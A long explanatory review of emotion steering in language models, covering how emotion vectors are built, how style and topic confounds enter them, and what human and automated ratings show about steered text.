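# Whether emotion steering in language models changes the emotion expressed or the style and discourse of the text

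## What emotion steering is, and what it might be changing

Emotion steering changes what a large language model writes without retraining the model or rewording its instructions. While the model runs, a researcher adds a vector, which is a long list of numbers, to the numbers the model is computing. The vector comes from text about one emotion, such as anger or joy, and the output usually turns angrier or more joyful. Some researchers want to use the technique to adjust an assistant's tone, and others use it to study how models represent feeling. They disagree about what the vector acts on. Researchers can't tell from a single anger score whether steering changed the emotion a reply conveys, its wording and punctuation, how it organizes its points, or how broken its sentences are.

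### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the last token's final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations.

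Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this the residual stream. It starts as the token's original vector, and each layer takes the current sum as input and adds its output to it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Anything added stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Steering depends on this structure, because later layers process a vector added from outside in the same way as one that an earlier layer produced.

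### The steering rule

The intervention is one line of arithmetic:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token position, *v* is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength, a single number. The arrow means that the sum replaces the old *h* before the next layer uses it. A positive α moves the activations towards whatever *v* represents, and a negative α moves them away from it. Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, add α*v* at one layer, for every token the model generates. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, add it at three layers and all token positions. Both procedures are activation steering, and *v* is an emotion vector when it comes from text about an emotion.

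Values of α from different papers are not on the same scale. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) used strengths of 8 to 14 for Llama 3.1 8B and 200 to 1,200 for Gemma 2 9B. They attribute this mainly to the different lengths of the two models' stored vectors, but those lengths differ by little more than a factor of two, so a difference in the typical size of the models' activations is a more likely cause. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, avoids the problem by stating strength as a fraction of the residual stream's average length at the steered layer.

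### Where the vector comes from

Researchers usually compute the steering vector *v* by averaging the model's activations at one layer over many texts that express the emotion, then subtracting the average over comparison texts, which may be neutral or express other emotions. This method relies on models representing some concepts as straight-line directions in activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among these concepts. But the subtraction removes only what the two groups of texts have in common. If the angry texts are also shorter and ruder than the comparison texts, *v* contains shortness and rudeness as well as anger.

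Vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on the model's activations. In the version described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024), one layer converts the activations into a large set of "features" and a second layer rebuilds the activations from them. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and heavy use of features, so that only a few are active for any given token. Each feature has its own direction, so a researcher who finds a feature that responds to angry text can use its direction as *v*. Many features look like single concepts, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, calls them only "potentially interpretable", so a feature labelled "anger" still needs testing.

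A quick first test is the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The result shows which tokens the vector makes more or less likely. For the "angry" vector of Sofroniew and colleagues, the top tokens include "rage", "fury" and a swear word. Their "sad" vector makes "grief" and "tears" more likely and the exclamation mark less likely. Because these lists mix names of feelings with swearing and punctuation, it is hard to tell from them whether a vector changes emotion or style. The lens also leaves out whatever the later layers do with the vector, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found it unreliable on some models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo.

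Some researchers steer along two general scales instead of named emotions, as in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026). Psychologists often place emotions by valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. Anger, for example, is unpleasant and excited. Arousal is harder to interpret in writing, because a text about an excited person and a text full of exclamation marks can both score high on it.

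### Four ways in which a steered text can differ

Emotional content is which emotion a text names, describes or implies, and whose emotion it is. Expressive style is how the content is expressed, through word choice, formality, punctuation, intensity and imagery. Discourse is how the text is organised beyond single sentences, including the order of points, the evidence and reasoning, the writer's stance and how the writer addresses the reader. Fluency is whether the text is grammatical, coherent and free of pointless repetition.

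Suppose a hotel cancels a guest's booking, and an unsteered model drafts this reply for the guest: "You have cancelled my booking. Please (1) refund the deposit, (2) explain the cancellation and (3) suggest another hotel." Steering might produce any of the following.

(a) "I am angry that you have cancelled my booking. Please (1) refund the deposit, (2) explain the cancellation and (3) suggest another hotel."

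(b) "Cancelled? Two days before I travel?! (1) Refund the deposit. Today. (2) Explain this! (3) Another hotel. Which one?!"

(c) "Now that you have cancelled my booking, please refund the deposit. An explanation would help me to plan, and because I still need somewhere to stay, please suggest another hotel."

(d) "Angry booking you cancel rage rage the damn refund furious hotel hate hate the angry."

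Reply (a) adds a named emotion and changes nothing else. Reply (b) names no emotion, but any reader would infer one from the fragments and punctuation. Reply (c) is as calm as the original, but it turns the list into connected prose and gives reasons for the requests. Reply (d) is no longer fluent.

The linguist Monika Bednarek's *Emotion Talk Across Corpora* (2008) provides terms for the contrast between (a) and (b). "Emotion talk" denotes an emotion ("I'm really angry"), while "emotional talk" signals one through such means as punctuation, repetition, intensifiers and swearing. Bednarek also records whose emotion it is. A calm speaker who reports that somebody else was very angry is producing emotion talk.

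An emotion classifier, a program that assigns emotion labels to text, could give (a), (b) and (d) similar scores for anger. The word itself would be enough in (a), the agitated phrasing in (b) and the many angry words in (d). Sorting texts by emotion does not even require word order. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) represented each of a set of short stories by the plain average of fixed word vectors, which is the same for a story and a scrambled copy of it. The averages still separated twelve emotions well. A story about the emotion in question outscored a story about a different one roughly 84 to 88 percent of the time, although the stories avoided naming the emotion. Many classifiers do use word order, so this does not prove that they would all score (d) as angry, but it does show that vocabulary alone can raise a score substantially.

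Human readers can respond in the same way. Choi and Weber had three people rate single sentences written by a steered Llama 3 70B model on a scale of 1 to 10. Sentences steered towards joy averaged 7.29 for valence and 8.45 for coherence. Those steered towards anger averaged 1.08 for valence, close to the minimum, and 2.43 for coherence, and about 40 percent of their recognisable words were expletives. The anger sentences were therefore both the closest to (d) and the furthest from emotionally neutral.

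A separate comprehensibility score, like the one *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) reports alongside its human emotion ratings, would detect (d). Perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, is a poor substitute because repetitive text is highly predictable and can therefore pass, as Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. Neither check would distinguish (a) from (b) or detect a change in (c).

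### Why "emotion or style" is the wrong choice

People express emotion through style, so the two overlap. Without its fragments and punctuation, (b) would convey little anger. Bednarek notes that first-person statements such as "I love" both denote and signal a feeling, and she separates the two strictly, partly to keep the analysis manageable. A useful experiment therefore has to hold either emotion or style fixed and test whether the other still changes. For example, it could test whether a steered reply still conveys anger when its register, punctuation and layout match those of the unsteered reply, and whether the register still shifts when the emotion stays the same.

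It is hard to vary the emotion of a text without also varying its vocabulary. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) provides emotional vignettes written without emotion keywords, and a standard list of emotion words did not distinguish its eight emotions, so it does control for explicit emotion vocabulary. The stories Barenholtz used also avoided naming the emotion, but averaged word vectors still sorted them by emotion, since stories about grief share much of their vocabulary even if the word "grief" never appears. The two studies used different texts and tools, so they do not conflict, but passing a keyword check does not rule out other differences in vocabulary between emotions.

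Researchers have also changed what they call the thing they steer. In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) treated emotion as a style, like positive or negative sentiment or Shakespearean English. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) reported changes in "emotional tone and content" as a single result. Sofroniew and colleagues write of emotion concepts. Konen's group and Sofroniew's both start from a difference of average activations, so the move from "style" to "concept" is mostly a change of interpretation. Supporting that interpretation requires evidence beyond successful steering.

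### The rival explanations and what each predicts

Sofroniew and colleagues favour the reading that the vector represents the concept of an emotion, general enough to apply across many situations. In one of their tests, they changed only the dose in a sentence about taking Tylenol, and the activity along their emotion vectors changed with the danger, which vocabulary can hardly explain. However, this test shows what the vectors respond to, not what adding them does to a reply. If the concept explanation also holds for steering, an anger vector should make both a solicitor's letter and a diary angry, each in its own style. It should also have an effect when style is matched, and it should affect choices when the output is a single character, which leaves no room for style.

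Perhaps the vector instead encodes a style of writing, such as short sentences, exclamation marks and swearing. Steering would then make even emotionally neutral text, such as instructions for descaling a kettle, sound agitated. A vector made from agitated but unemotional text would have about the same effect, and an emotion vector built from texts with matched style would lose most of its effect. A narrower proposal is that steering changes how likely individual words are. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* calls this "lexical mediation" and applies it to refusals: words typical of refusing lie towards the unpleasant, low-arousal side, so steering towards higher arousal makes them less likely.

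A vector could also carry both emotion and style, because they go together in human text. Angry people often write in bursts, so an average over their writing will pick up both the anger and the bursts. If so, ordinary emotion vectors should change both, while more carefully built ones should change one without the other. Presa and de Oliveira report a separation of this kind, with different sparse-autoencoder features for naming an emotion and for showing it without naming it. An anger vector could make text informal even if it points well away from an informality vector, so comparing their directions is not enough to tell whether the anger vector also carries style. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and similarity between the vectors accounted for at most 23 percent of the coupling.

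Steering might mostly disturb the model, with readers and classifiers mistaking the damage for emotional intensity. Researchers can test this with a random-direction control, which adds an arbitrary vector of the same length as the emotion vector. If disturbance fully explains the effect, the random vector should raise emotion scores about as much as the emotion vector does, and scores should rise only where fluency falls. Some findings fit this explanation. Macocco and colleagues found that steering methods that succeeded in inserting a topic often made the text much less fluent, partly through repetition, and Konen and colleagues sometimes got nonsense when the steering strength was too high.

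Choi and Weber's joy and anger results count against the pure version of the interference account. They pushed directly toward each emotion along the line between the two, by equal amounts in opposite directions. The push toward joy gave fluent, cheerful sentences and the push toward anger gave garbled profanity, so the size of the disturbance cannot account for the difference. Strength still matters, though. In *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026), moderate steering largely preserved the original meaning, while stronger steering increased emotional intensity but moved the text away from it. One vector may therefore act like an emotion concept at a low α and like plain interference at a high one, so an experiment run at a single strength could support either account.

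## What the source texts put into an emotion vector

An emotion vector picks up every average difference between its source texts and the comparison texts, so a researcher can check before steering whether the angry texts, for example, also differ from the others in style. In most published recipes they probably do, and researchers often request the difference in their instructions for producing the texts.

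### The arithmetic of a difference of averages

Suppose a model's activation for a text is a sum of parts: some amount of an emotion direction *e*, some of a style direction *s*, some of a topic direction *t*, and random variation from everything else. Averaging the angry texts, averaging the comparison texts and subtracting gives

*v* ≈ *a*·*e* + *b*·*s* + *c*·*t*

An anger vector made from the difference between angry texts and comparison texts captures how the two sets differ in anger, style and topic. It is a pure emotion vector only if the two sets do not differ in style or topic.

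In an invented example, every angry story scores 1 for anger and every comparison story scores 0. Clipped, breathless sentences appear in 80 of every 100 angry stories and 30 of every 100 comparison stories, and half the stories in each group take place at work. The differences between the groups are *a* = 1 − 0 = 1 for anger, *b* = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for clipped sentences and *c* = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the work setting, so *v* ≈ *e* + 0.5*s*. Steering with α = 4 pushes the model 4 units towards anger and 2 units towards clipped sentences.

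Using more stories reduces the noise in the emotion vector but doesn't remove the style. Suppose everything else about a story shifts its activation at random, with a standard deviation of 2 along each direction. With 100 stories per group, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(2/100), or about 0.28, so the estimate of *b* could easily fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 10,000 stories per group, the standard error is about 0.03, and the estimate is very close to 0.5.

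If clipped sentences were equally common in both groups, *b* would be zero. One way to achieve this is to use hand-written minimal pairs, which differ in only one respect. The choice of comparison texts matters as much as the choice of angry ones. If the angry stories are 80 percent clipped, *b* is 0 when they are compared with fearful stories that are also 80 percent clipped, and 0.7 with calm stories that are 10 percent clipped.

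Researchers who want to steer style have the reverse problem. If their formal and informal texts don't match closely in content, the difference between them encodes meaning as well as style. Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) call this "content pollution" in *Causal-Steer* and avoid it without using matched texts. They train a small add-on to the model's weights on formal text, run the same input through the model with and without the add-on, and subtract one set of activations from the other. Because the input is identical, its content largely cancels. When they left out this subtraction, the difficulty score of text steered towards complexity fell modestly, from 8.42 to 7.90.

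The method was tested on complexity, toxicity and formality. It might not work for emotion, because an add-on trained on angry stories learns whatever separates those stories from the rest. If 80 percent of them use clipped sentences, the add-on learns clipped sentences, and its weights reintroduce *b*.

### Labelled comments and matched scenarios

The 2024 method of Konen and colleagues controls the least for differences other than emotion. They took about 5,000 Reddit comments, already labelled by emotion, that fell clearly into one of six categories. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its comments and subtracted the average over all the others. They did not match topic, length or wording. If people on Reddit swear more when they are angry, the anger vector will include swearing, along with whatever they tend to be angry about. The same paper's data for Shakespearean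 English were better controlled, because each passage came with a modern translation and most of the meaning cancelled in the subtraction. The Reddit comments couldn't be paired this way, since an angry comment has no joyful translation. For Konen's group the mixture was hardly a flaw, because they were treating emotion as a style.

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same situations for every emotion. They built 160 everyday scenarios, each with a positive, a neutral and a negative outcome, and described the resulting 480 events without explicit emotion words. A small Llama model then responded to each event six times, instructed to express a different emotion each time. They subtracted the average of the six activations from each one. This cancels whatever the six versions share, including the scenario and the event, so *c* is close to zero. The resulting vectors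 produced the intended emotion in 91 percent of held-out cases.

However, the manner of an angry answer comes from the model itself, and if the model's angry answers are consistently clipped, *b* remains after the subtraction.

The vectors may also pick up the wording of the instruction. Wang and colleagues record the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, when the six versions differ only in the instruction. The activation may reflect preparation for the feeling and manner of an angry reply, but it may also encode the word "anger" from the instruction. A simple classifier separates the six emotions perfectly at the first layer, where the model has had almost no chance to work out what an angry answer to this event would be. The earliest vectors therefore probably encode little more than the instruction. The team steered at layers 11 to 20, where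 the vectors may contain much more.

### Stories that avoid the emotion word

Sofroniew and colleagues used a much larger set of 205,200 stories, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. Every emotion had the same topics, such as a neighbour's fence or a missed promotion, so topics were roughly balanced across emotions. The researchers told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. They averaged activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then subtracted the average over all 171 emotions. This removes anything common to the whole collection, such as the fact that every text is a short piece of fiction, but not a style that is more common with some emotions than with others.

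The prompt encourages that kind of style with its instruction to convey the emotion through actions, physical sensations, dialogue, "tone of voice", thoughts and surroundings. In the sample stories, one angry narrator says "I'd asked Doug three times—three times—to trim that tree" and a little later uses "My roof." as a whole sentence. A calm cook's story describes steady knife strokes in even sentences. Two of the five nervous characters wipe their palms on their jeans, and two of the five surprised ones have a jaw that goes slack. Five stories per emotion are too few to measure anything, but they make it unsafe to assume that *b* is zero.

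Sofroniew and colleagues offer evidence that the vectors mainly represent emotion. On the original stories, the vectors respond most strongly where a passage expresses the emotion or lets the reader infer it. That counts against confounds spread evenly through a story, such as its setting. It is weaker evidence against a style confound, because the writing style also becomes angrier in the passage where a character gets angry. The researchers think some confounds from the dataset probably remain.

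They also tried to separate what a character feels from what the character says. In a further set of dialogues, a preamble described a speaker's emotion, and the speaker then expressed it, hid it or talked about something else. A classifier trained on all these dialogues had to identify the speaker's emotion from fifteen options. It was right 71 percent of the time when the speaker expressed the emotion naturally and 39 percent of the time when the speaker discussed a neutral topic, compared with about 7 percent by chance. The classifier might have provided an emotion vector with little style in it, but on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little discernible emotion, and the researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training data.

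### Why neutral text cannot remove an emotional style

The last step in the recipe is a clean-up. Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that things unrelated to emotion sometimes affected activity along their vectors, so they ran the model on emotionally neutral text and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They kept the leading directions *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, enough to explain 50 percent of the variance, and removed from each emotion vector the part that lies along them:

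*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*p*₁)*p*₁ − (*v*·*p*₂)*p*₂ − …

This removes a component of *v* only if the neutral texts vary along it. The neutral texts here are conversations between a person and an AI assistant about topics such as code, history and practical tasks, and their prompt forbids all feeling, even pleasantries like "Great question!" They vary in subject and format, but none of them is breathless, so any breathlessness component would stay in *v*.

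In the invented example, suppose that the vector started as *e* + 0.5*s* + 0.2*t*, that the three directions are at right angles, and that the neutral conversations vary only in topic. Then *p*₁ = *t*, the clean-up subtracts 0.2*t*, and *e* + 0.5*s* remains. Removing the style as well would require a neutral collection with both clipped and flowing texts, different enough for style to show up among the leading components. For example, the collection could include both agitated and calm instructions for descaling a kettle.

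The clean-up changes rather little in practice. Sofroniew and colleagues report that it smoothed some token-to-token fluctuation and that their qualitative findings hold without it. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the method on Google's Gemma 2 27B and found that the clean-up removed 18 percent of the vectors' variance but raised the correlation between their main axis and human ratings of pleasantness only from 0.68 to 0.72. A finding that holds with and without the clean-up doesn't depend on the confounds it removes, though it may still depend on others.

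### EmoVec

*Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* presents a more elaborate method called EmoVec. It uses 160 everyday scenarios for each of eight emotions, half for building the vectors and half for testing them. For each scenario, the model writes one neutral answer and one emotional answer, and EmoVec subtracts the average activation of the first from that of the second. This mostly cancels the scenario but not the style, because the two prompts prescribe different styles. The neutral prompt specifies "factual, objective, and concise statements only", while the emotional prompt specifies emotion words, descriptive phrases and figurative language. A judge model then scores the answers, and EmoVec keeps the pairs that score well. The top score band for emotional answers requires highly vivid writing, with imagery or figures of speech. In terms of the example, *b*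 is about as large as it can be, since nearly every emotional answer has the vivid style and hardly any neutral answer does.

EmoVec then cleans these differences in three steps:

1. From each pair's difference, subtract the average difference for that emotion.
2. Find the directions along which the centred differences from all pairs vary most, and remove the leading ones as scenario-related.
3. For each emotion, take the direction along which the remaining differences vary most, and use it as the vector.

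The first step is odd because it subtracts the average difference between emotional and neutral answers, which other recipes keep as their emotion vector. The subtraction removes the style common to all the pairs, but it also removes the common emotion, leaving only how each scenario differs from the average.

Suppose three scenarios shift the activation by 0.8, 1 and 1.2 units along *e*, and by 0.5 units each along *s*. After centring, the shifts are −0.2, 0 and 0.2 along *e* and zero along *s*. If the second step doesn't change this variation, the third step recovers *e* alone. But if the answers are all equally angry and differ only in how figurative they are, the same procedure recovers *s*. The published equations also don't determine whether the final vector points towards more of the quality or less.

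The paper describes the centred differences as noise from scenario-specific variation. It also reports that the cleaned differences form a separate, compact cluster for each emotion. The clusters can't be separate if the first step works as written, because subtracting each emotion's own average would give all eight the same centre. The code may well do something different from the equations, in which case the average emotion and the average style could still be in the vectors.

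Whatever they contain, the vectors have an effect. The paper reports these figures for Qwen2.5-7B, with a judge model (GPT-4o) scoring emotion from 0 to 100:

| Steering strength | Emotion score | Similarity to unsteered reply (Sentence-BERT) | Similarity to unsteered reply (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 1.000 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 0.918 | 90.6 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 0.887 | 86.9 |
| 50 | 84.2 | 0.801 | 76.8 |

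Sentence-BERT turns each reply into a vector meant to capture its meaning, and the score measures how similar two replies' vectors are. The top row compares a reply with itself, so its score is 1. Two unsteered replies to the same question would score below 1 because the model samples words partly at random, but the paper doesn't report that score. Some of the drop at strength 5 may therefore come from random sampling rather than steering.

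Both similarity columns measure meaning, so a reply that made the same points in more florid language could keep a high similarity score while its emotion score rose. At low strengths, the emotion score rises and the meaning stays much the same. That pattern would fit a vector that changed only style, but it would also fit one that added emotion and left the advice unchanged.

Where EmoVec adds its vector also matters. It does so after the final layer, so no later layer can build on the change. At every step, the vector makes roughly the same set of words more likely and another set less likely. It can change how a reply is organised only indirectly, through the words already chosen.

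Such changes do occur. In one example, when a user complains of a dull routine, the unsteered reply soon turns to suggestions, while the steered reply opens with "It sounds really exhausting". In a test on 500 counselling questions, a version of EmoVec that sets its steering strength automatically raised Qwen's score for emotional richness from 66.1 to 78.8 and hardly changed its completeness score (85.0 to 84.5). But the scoring guide's top band for emotion mentions imagery and metaphors, so vivid writing may account for some of the gain in emotional richness.

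### Changing the model and changing the stories

If a vector contains incidental features of its source texts, it should change when the texts change. Several groups have repeated the story-based method, and most check the result by finding the one or two directions along which the emotion vectors differ most, then correlating each emotion's position with human ratings. Sofroniew and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between the first direction and valence, and 0.66 between the second and arousal, for the 45 emotions that had ratings.

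Hollowell repeated the design with a different model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new set of 205,200 stories, which Hollowell ran through Gemma 2 27B, a base model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The correlation was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because it appears only in the later layers and only with the full set of emotions. With random subsets of 27 emotions, the typical correlation falls to 0.43.

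This is good evidence that the layout does not come from Claude's training as an assistant, but poor evidence about style, because both models processed fiction by the same author, written to the same prompt. *b* is mainly a property of the stories, so any model that can detect clipped sentences will pick it up. Hollowell hand-checked 300 stories and found that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion and that none used its name, but he did not check their style. He limits his claim to emotion "as Claude renders it in fiction".

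He also ran a comparison without any language processing. He took the fixed vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer runs, averaged them over the same stories and applied the same procedure to the averages. This method ignores word order, yet the pattern of similarities among the 171 emotions matched the pattern deep in the network at 0.88, on a scale where 1 is identical. The correlation with valence was already 0.48. Barenholtz's results with averaged word vectors are consistent with this.

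So a good part of the layout comes from vocabulary, even though the stories avoid the emotion words. Vocabulary reflects both what happens in a story and how the narrator tells it, so this doesn't show that the vectors are stylistic. But it makes a sensible-looking map of emotions weak evidence that the model has an abstract concept of each one. Arousal depends less on vocabulary. Its correlation is only 0.18 in the fixed vectors, against 0.67 deep in the network, so the network must compute most of it.

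Hollowell's tests on 47,274 ordinary documents suggest what else the stories put into the vectors. He looked at the twenty passages that most strongly activated each of sixteen fear-related vectors. These 320 results included only 72 distinct peaks, and he says these fear vectors behave like "a single racing-heart detector". This is a natural result of asking a writer to show fear through physical sensations. The vectors that stood out most clearly from ordinary text included "playful", "lazy", "amused" and "sleepy", which he calls "distinctive-register emotions". The vectors are not keyword detectors, however. The emotion's own word appeared in 148 of the top documents, but the strongest response fell on that word in only nine of them.

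The stories themselves changed in a study by van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* Two open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, each wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, using essentially the same prompt as before. Each model then read both sets. The highest correlations at any layer were:

| Model reading | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
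|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.43 |

These results come from the best of 31 layers for Apertus and 40 for Gemma, so they look better than results from a typical layer would. When Gemma is run on its own stories, the valence correlation falls from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17. Nine stories per emotion also can't cover the hundred topics, so topics are less well balanced than in the original study.

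Still, the correlation for valence hardly depends on who wrote the stories, while the correlation for arousal at least doubles with Gemma's stories, whichever model processes them. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of excitement, but they have not checked. If they are right, the arousal axis depends heavily on how vividly an author tells a story, which is at least as much a matter of style as of emotion.

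Agreement on valence between sources is informative about style only if the sources differ in how style goes with emotion, and collections that share a prompt are unlikely to differ much. For example, the cosine similarity between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The invented vector *e* + 0.5*s* would have a similarity of 1 with a vector from another collection that had the same stylistic bias, and 0.89 with a pure emotion vector. The similarity would fall as low as 0.6 only with a vector from a collection whose angry stories were *less* clipped than the rest, by as much as the first collection's were more clipped.

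The same caution applies to the similar results that Sofroniew and colleagues got when they used dialogues instead of stories. They prompted for dialogues in which the emotions are evident in the speakers' "word choices, tone, and responses".

### From stories to photographs

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, used three models that accept both images and text. They built vectors for six emotions from seven sources: stories by three language models, two collections of photographed faces, artificial portraits and artificial scenes. Photographs contain no sentences, so a vector built from faces can share an emotion with a vector built from stories, but not sentence length or punctuation.

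Within one model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, which means that 2 to 10 percent of the text vector's squared length lies along the image vector. The rest could be style or other effects of reading prose. It could also be emotion that the model stores in different directions for text and images, and Xing and colleagues found some evidence for this. They computed the rotation that best aligned the text and image vectors for five emotions, then applied it to the sixth. For three of the four image sources, the similarity for the sixth emotion was between 0.29 and 0.53, well above the result with shuffled labels. The relations among the emotions are therefore partly the same in text and images, even where the vectors point in different directions.

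The source affected how the emotion vectors relate to each other more than the model did. One measure compares the pattern of similarities among the six emotions. Its median was 0.95 when different models used the same source, and 0.66 when one model used different sources. A second measure, less sensitive to such differences, gave 0.99 and 0.90. Six emotions make only fifteen pairs, so a single odd pair can change these numbers. Much of the disagreement came from RAF-DB, a collection of faces. Its vectors place disgust closer to happiness, while the other sources more often place it near anger. This is an example of *b* or *c* in pictures, because some peculiarity of the collection ends up in every vector built from it, in all three models.

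The steering results are the strongest evidence here that vectors from text contain more than a way of writing. Xing and colleagues added vectors at the positions where a model was processing a photograph of a face, then measured how likely it was to name each emotion. Vectors from stories shifted the answer about as much as vectors from faces, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. In one model, steering changed the emotion named for 47 percent of the faces but the gender named for only 2 percent, so it did not simply confuse the model about the picture.

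A vector that encoded only clipped sentences and exclamation marks should not make the model interpret a face as angry, so *a* is clearly above zero. However, the measured answer was itself an emotion word, and a vector could make that word more likely without changing how the model interprets the face. Adding the vector at the image positions, away from where the model produces its answer, makes this less likely. This evidence does not limit *b*, because a vector that changes how a model labels a face may also shorten the sentences in a letter the same model writes.

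## Whether steered text expresses the emotion that was asked for

Readers usually perceive the requested emotion in steered text, although some vectors also produce a related emotion and vectors for surprise often fail. The best evidence comes from *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, in which Diaoulé Diallo and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center had people rate the text. Choi and Weber also used three human raters, but they scored valence, not named emotions. Other teams have mostly used a classifier or a second language model to score the text. Some have measured success inside the steered model, which is a much weaker test because that measurement can rise even if the text doesn't change.

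### Ratings from 190 readers

Diallo and colleagues applied the method of Konen's group, which shares members with theirs, to a Llama 3 8B model and a larger set of labelled Reddit comments. They added each vector at every layer, at seven strengths from 0.05 to 0.35, while the model answered 19 prompts such as "Describe a piece of art" and "Write a letter to your parents".

Each of the 190 participants read 42 steered replies to a single prompt and six identical copies of the unsteered reply, in random order. They scored every text from 0 to 7 on how strongly it conveyed each of six emotions and on how comprehensible it was. The study collected more than 7,000 ratings. Because participants scored all six emotions for every text, the results also show when a vector added an emotion that wasn't requested.

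Ratings of the requested emotion rose with steering strength for five of the six emotions. Disgust went from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at the highest strength, and fear from 0.85 to 4.80. Anger and sadness rose less, to 3.10 and 3.54. Joy started at 2.57, since the unsteered replies were already fairly cheerful, and peaked at 4.63. Surprise fell slightly, from 1.47 to 1.18. The surprise vector came from 5,839 comments and the successful fear vector from only 814, so a shortage of examples does not explain the failure.

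The team recommends a steering strength of about 0.15, where the text is still clear. Readers rated unsteered text 5.8 to 5.9 for comprehensibility and text steered at 0.15 towards anger, disgust or fear about 5.7. At that strength, the requested emotion gains a modest 0.7 to 1.3 points. For every emotion except joy, most of the increase comes at higher strengths, where clarity is falling. How much clarity falls depends on the emotion. Text steered towards fear at 0.25 scored 4.03 for fear and still scored 5.22 for comprehensibility. Text steered towards disgust at 0.35 scored only 2.77 for comprehensibility.

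Text that was hard to comprehend did not score high on every emotion. The disgust vector at 0.35 produced some of the least comprehensible text in the study, but the text's fear rating was 0.92, almost the same as without steering.

In their abstract, the researchers give effect sizes of 0.616 for disgust, 0.540 for fear and 0.042 for surprise, and present them as the effect of moderate steering. These are values of partial eta squared, the share of variation in a set of ratings that is associated with one factor, after excluding variation explained by the other factors. The factor here is which emotion the team steered towards, across all eight strengths, including zero. So 0.616 means that disgust ratings depended heavily on whether the model had received the disgust vector or a different one. The researchers omit joy from the abstract, although it had the largest value, 0.618.

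The corresponding values for steering strength are lower, at 0.291 for disgust, 0.113 for fear and 0.043 for surprise. This is partly because they average over all six vectors, and the joy vector, for example, was not expected to make text more disgusted as its strength increased.

Individual readers often disagreed. The intraclass correlation is 1 if readers agree perfectly and near 0 if ratings depend on the reader and not on the text. For the five emotions that responded to steering, it was between 0.24 and 0.43 for a single reader and between 0.71 and 0.87 for the average of ten readers. The averages are therefore a fair guide to how a group sees a text, but a poor guide to how one user will see it. For surprise, even the average of ten readers reached only 0.28. This may be because steering failed for surprise, since readers have little to agree about if the texts hardly differ in it.

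The number of texts is a bigger limitation than the number of readers. Each combination of prompt, emotion and strength had a single reply, so every average covers 19 texts. The significance tests account for variation between readers, but they can't show how well the results would carry over to other prompts.

### Requested and perceived emotions

An emotion vector should raise the ratings for its own emotion more than it raises those for any other emotion, and more than any other vector raises them. Requiring the ratings for other emotions to stay at their unsteered levels would be too strict, because emotions overlap in ordinary writing too, and a furious letter may well sound disgusted.

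The averages that Diallo's team published allow this check for four of the vectors:

| Steered towards | Strength | Anger rating | Disgust rating | Fear rating | Joy rating | Sadness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 2.48 | 1.20 |
| Anger | 0.15 | 1.63 | 1.09 | 1.43 | 1.63 | 1.33 |
| Anger | 0.25 | 2.95 | 2.57 | 1.47 | 0.66 | 1.98 |
| Disgust | 0.15 | 1.81 | 1.98 | 1.48 | 1.01 | 2.17 |
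| Disgust | 0.25 | 2.97 | 4.54 | 1.76 | 0.26 | 2.12 |
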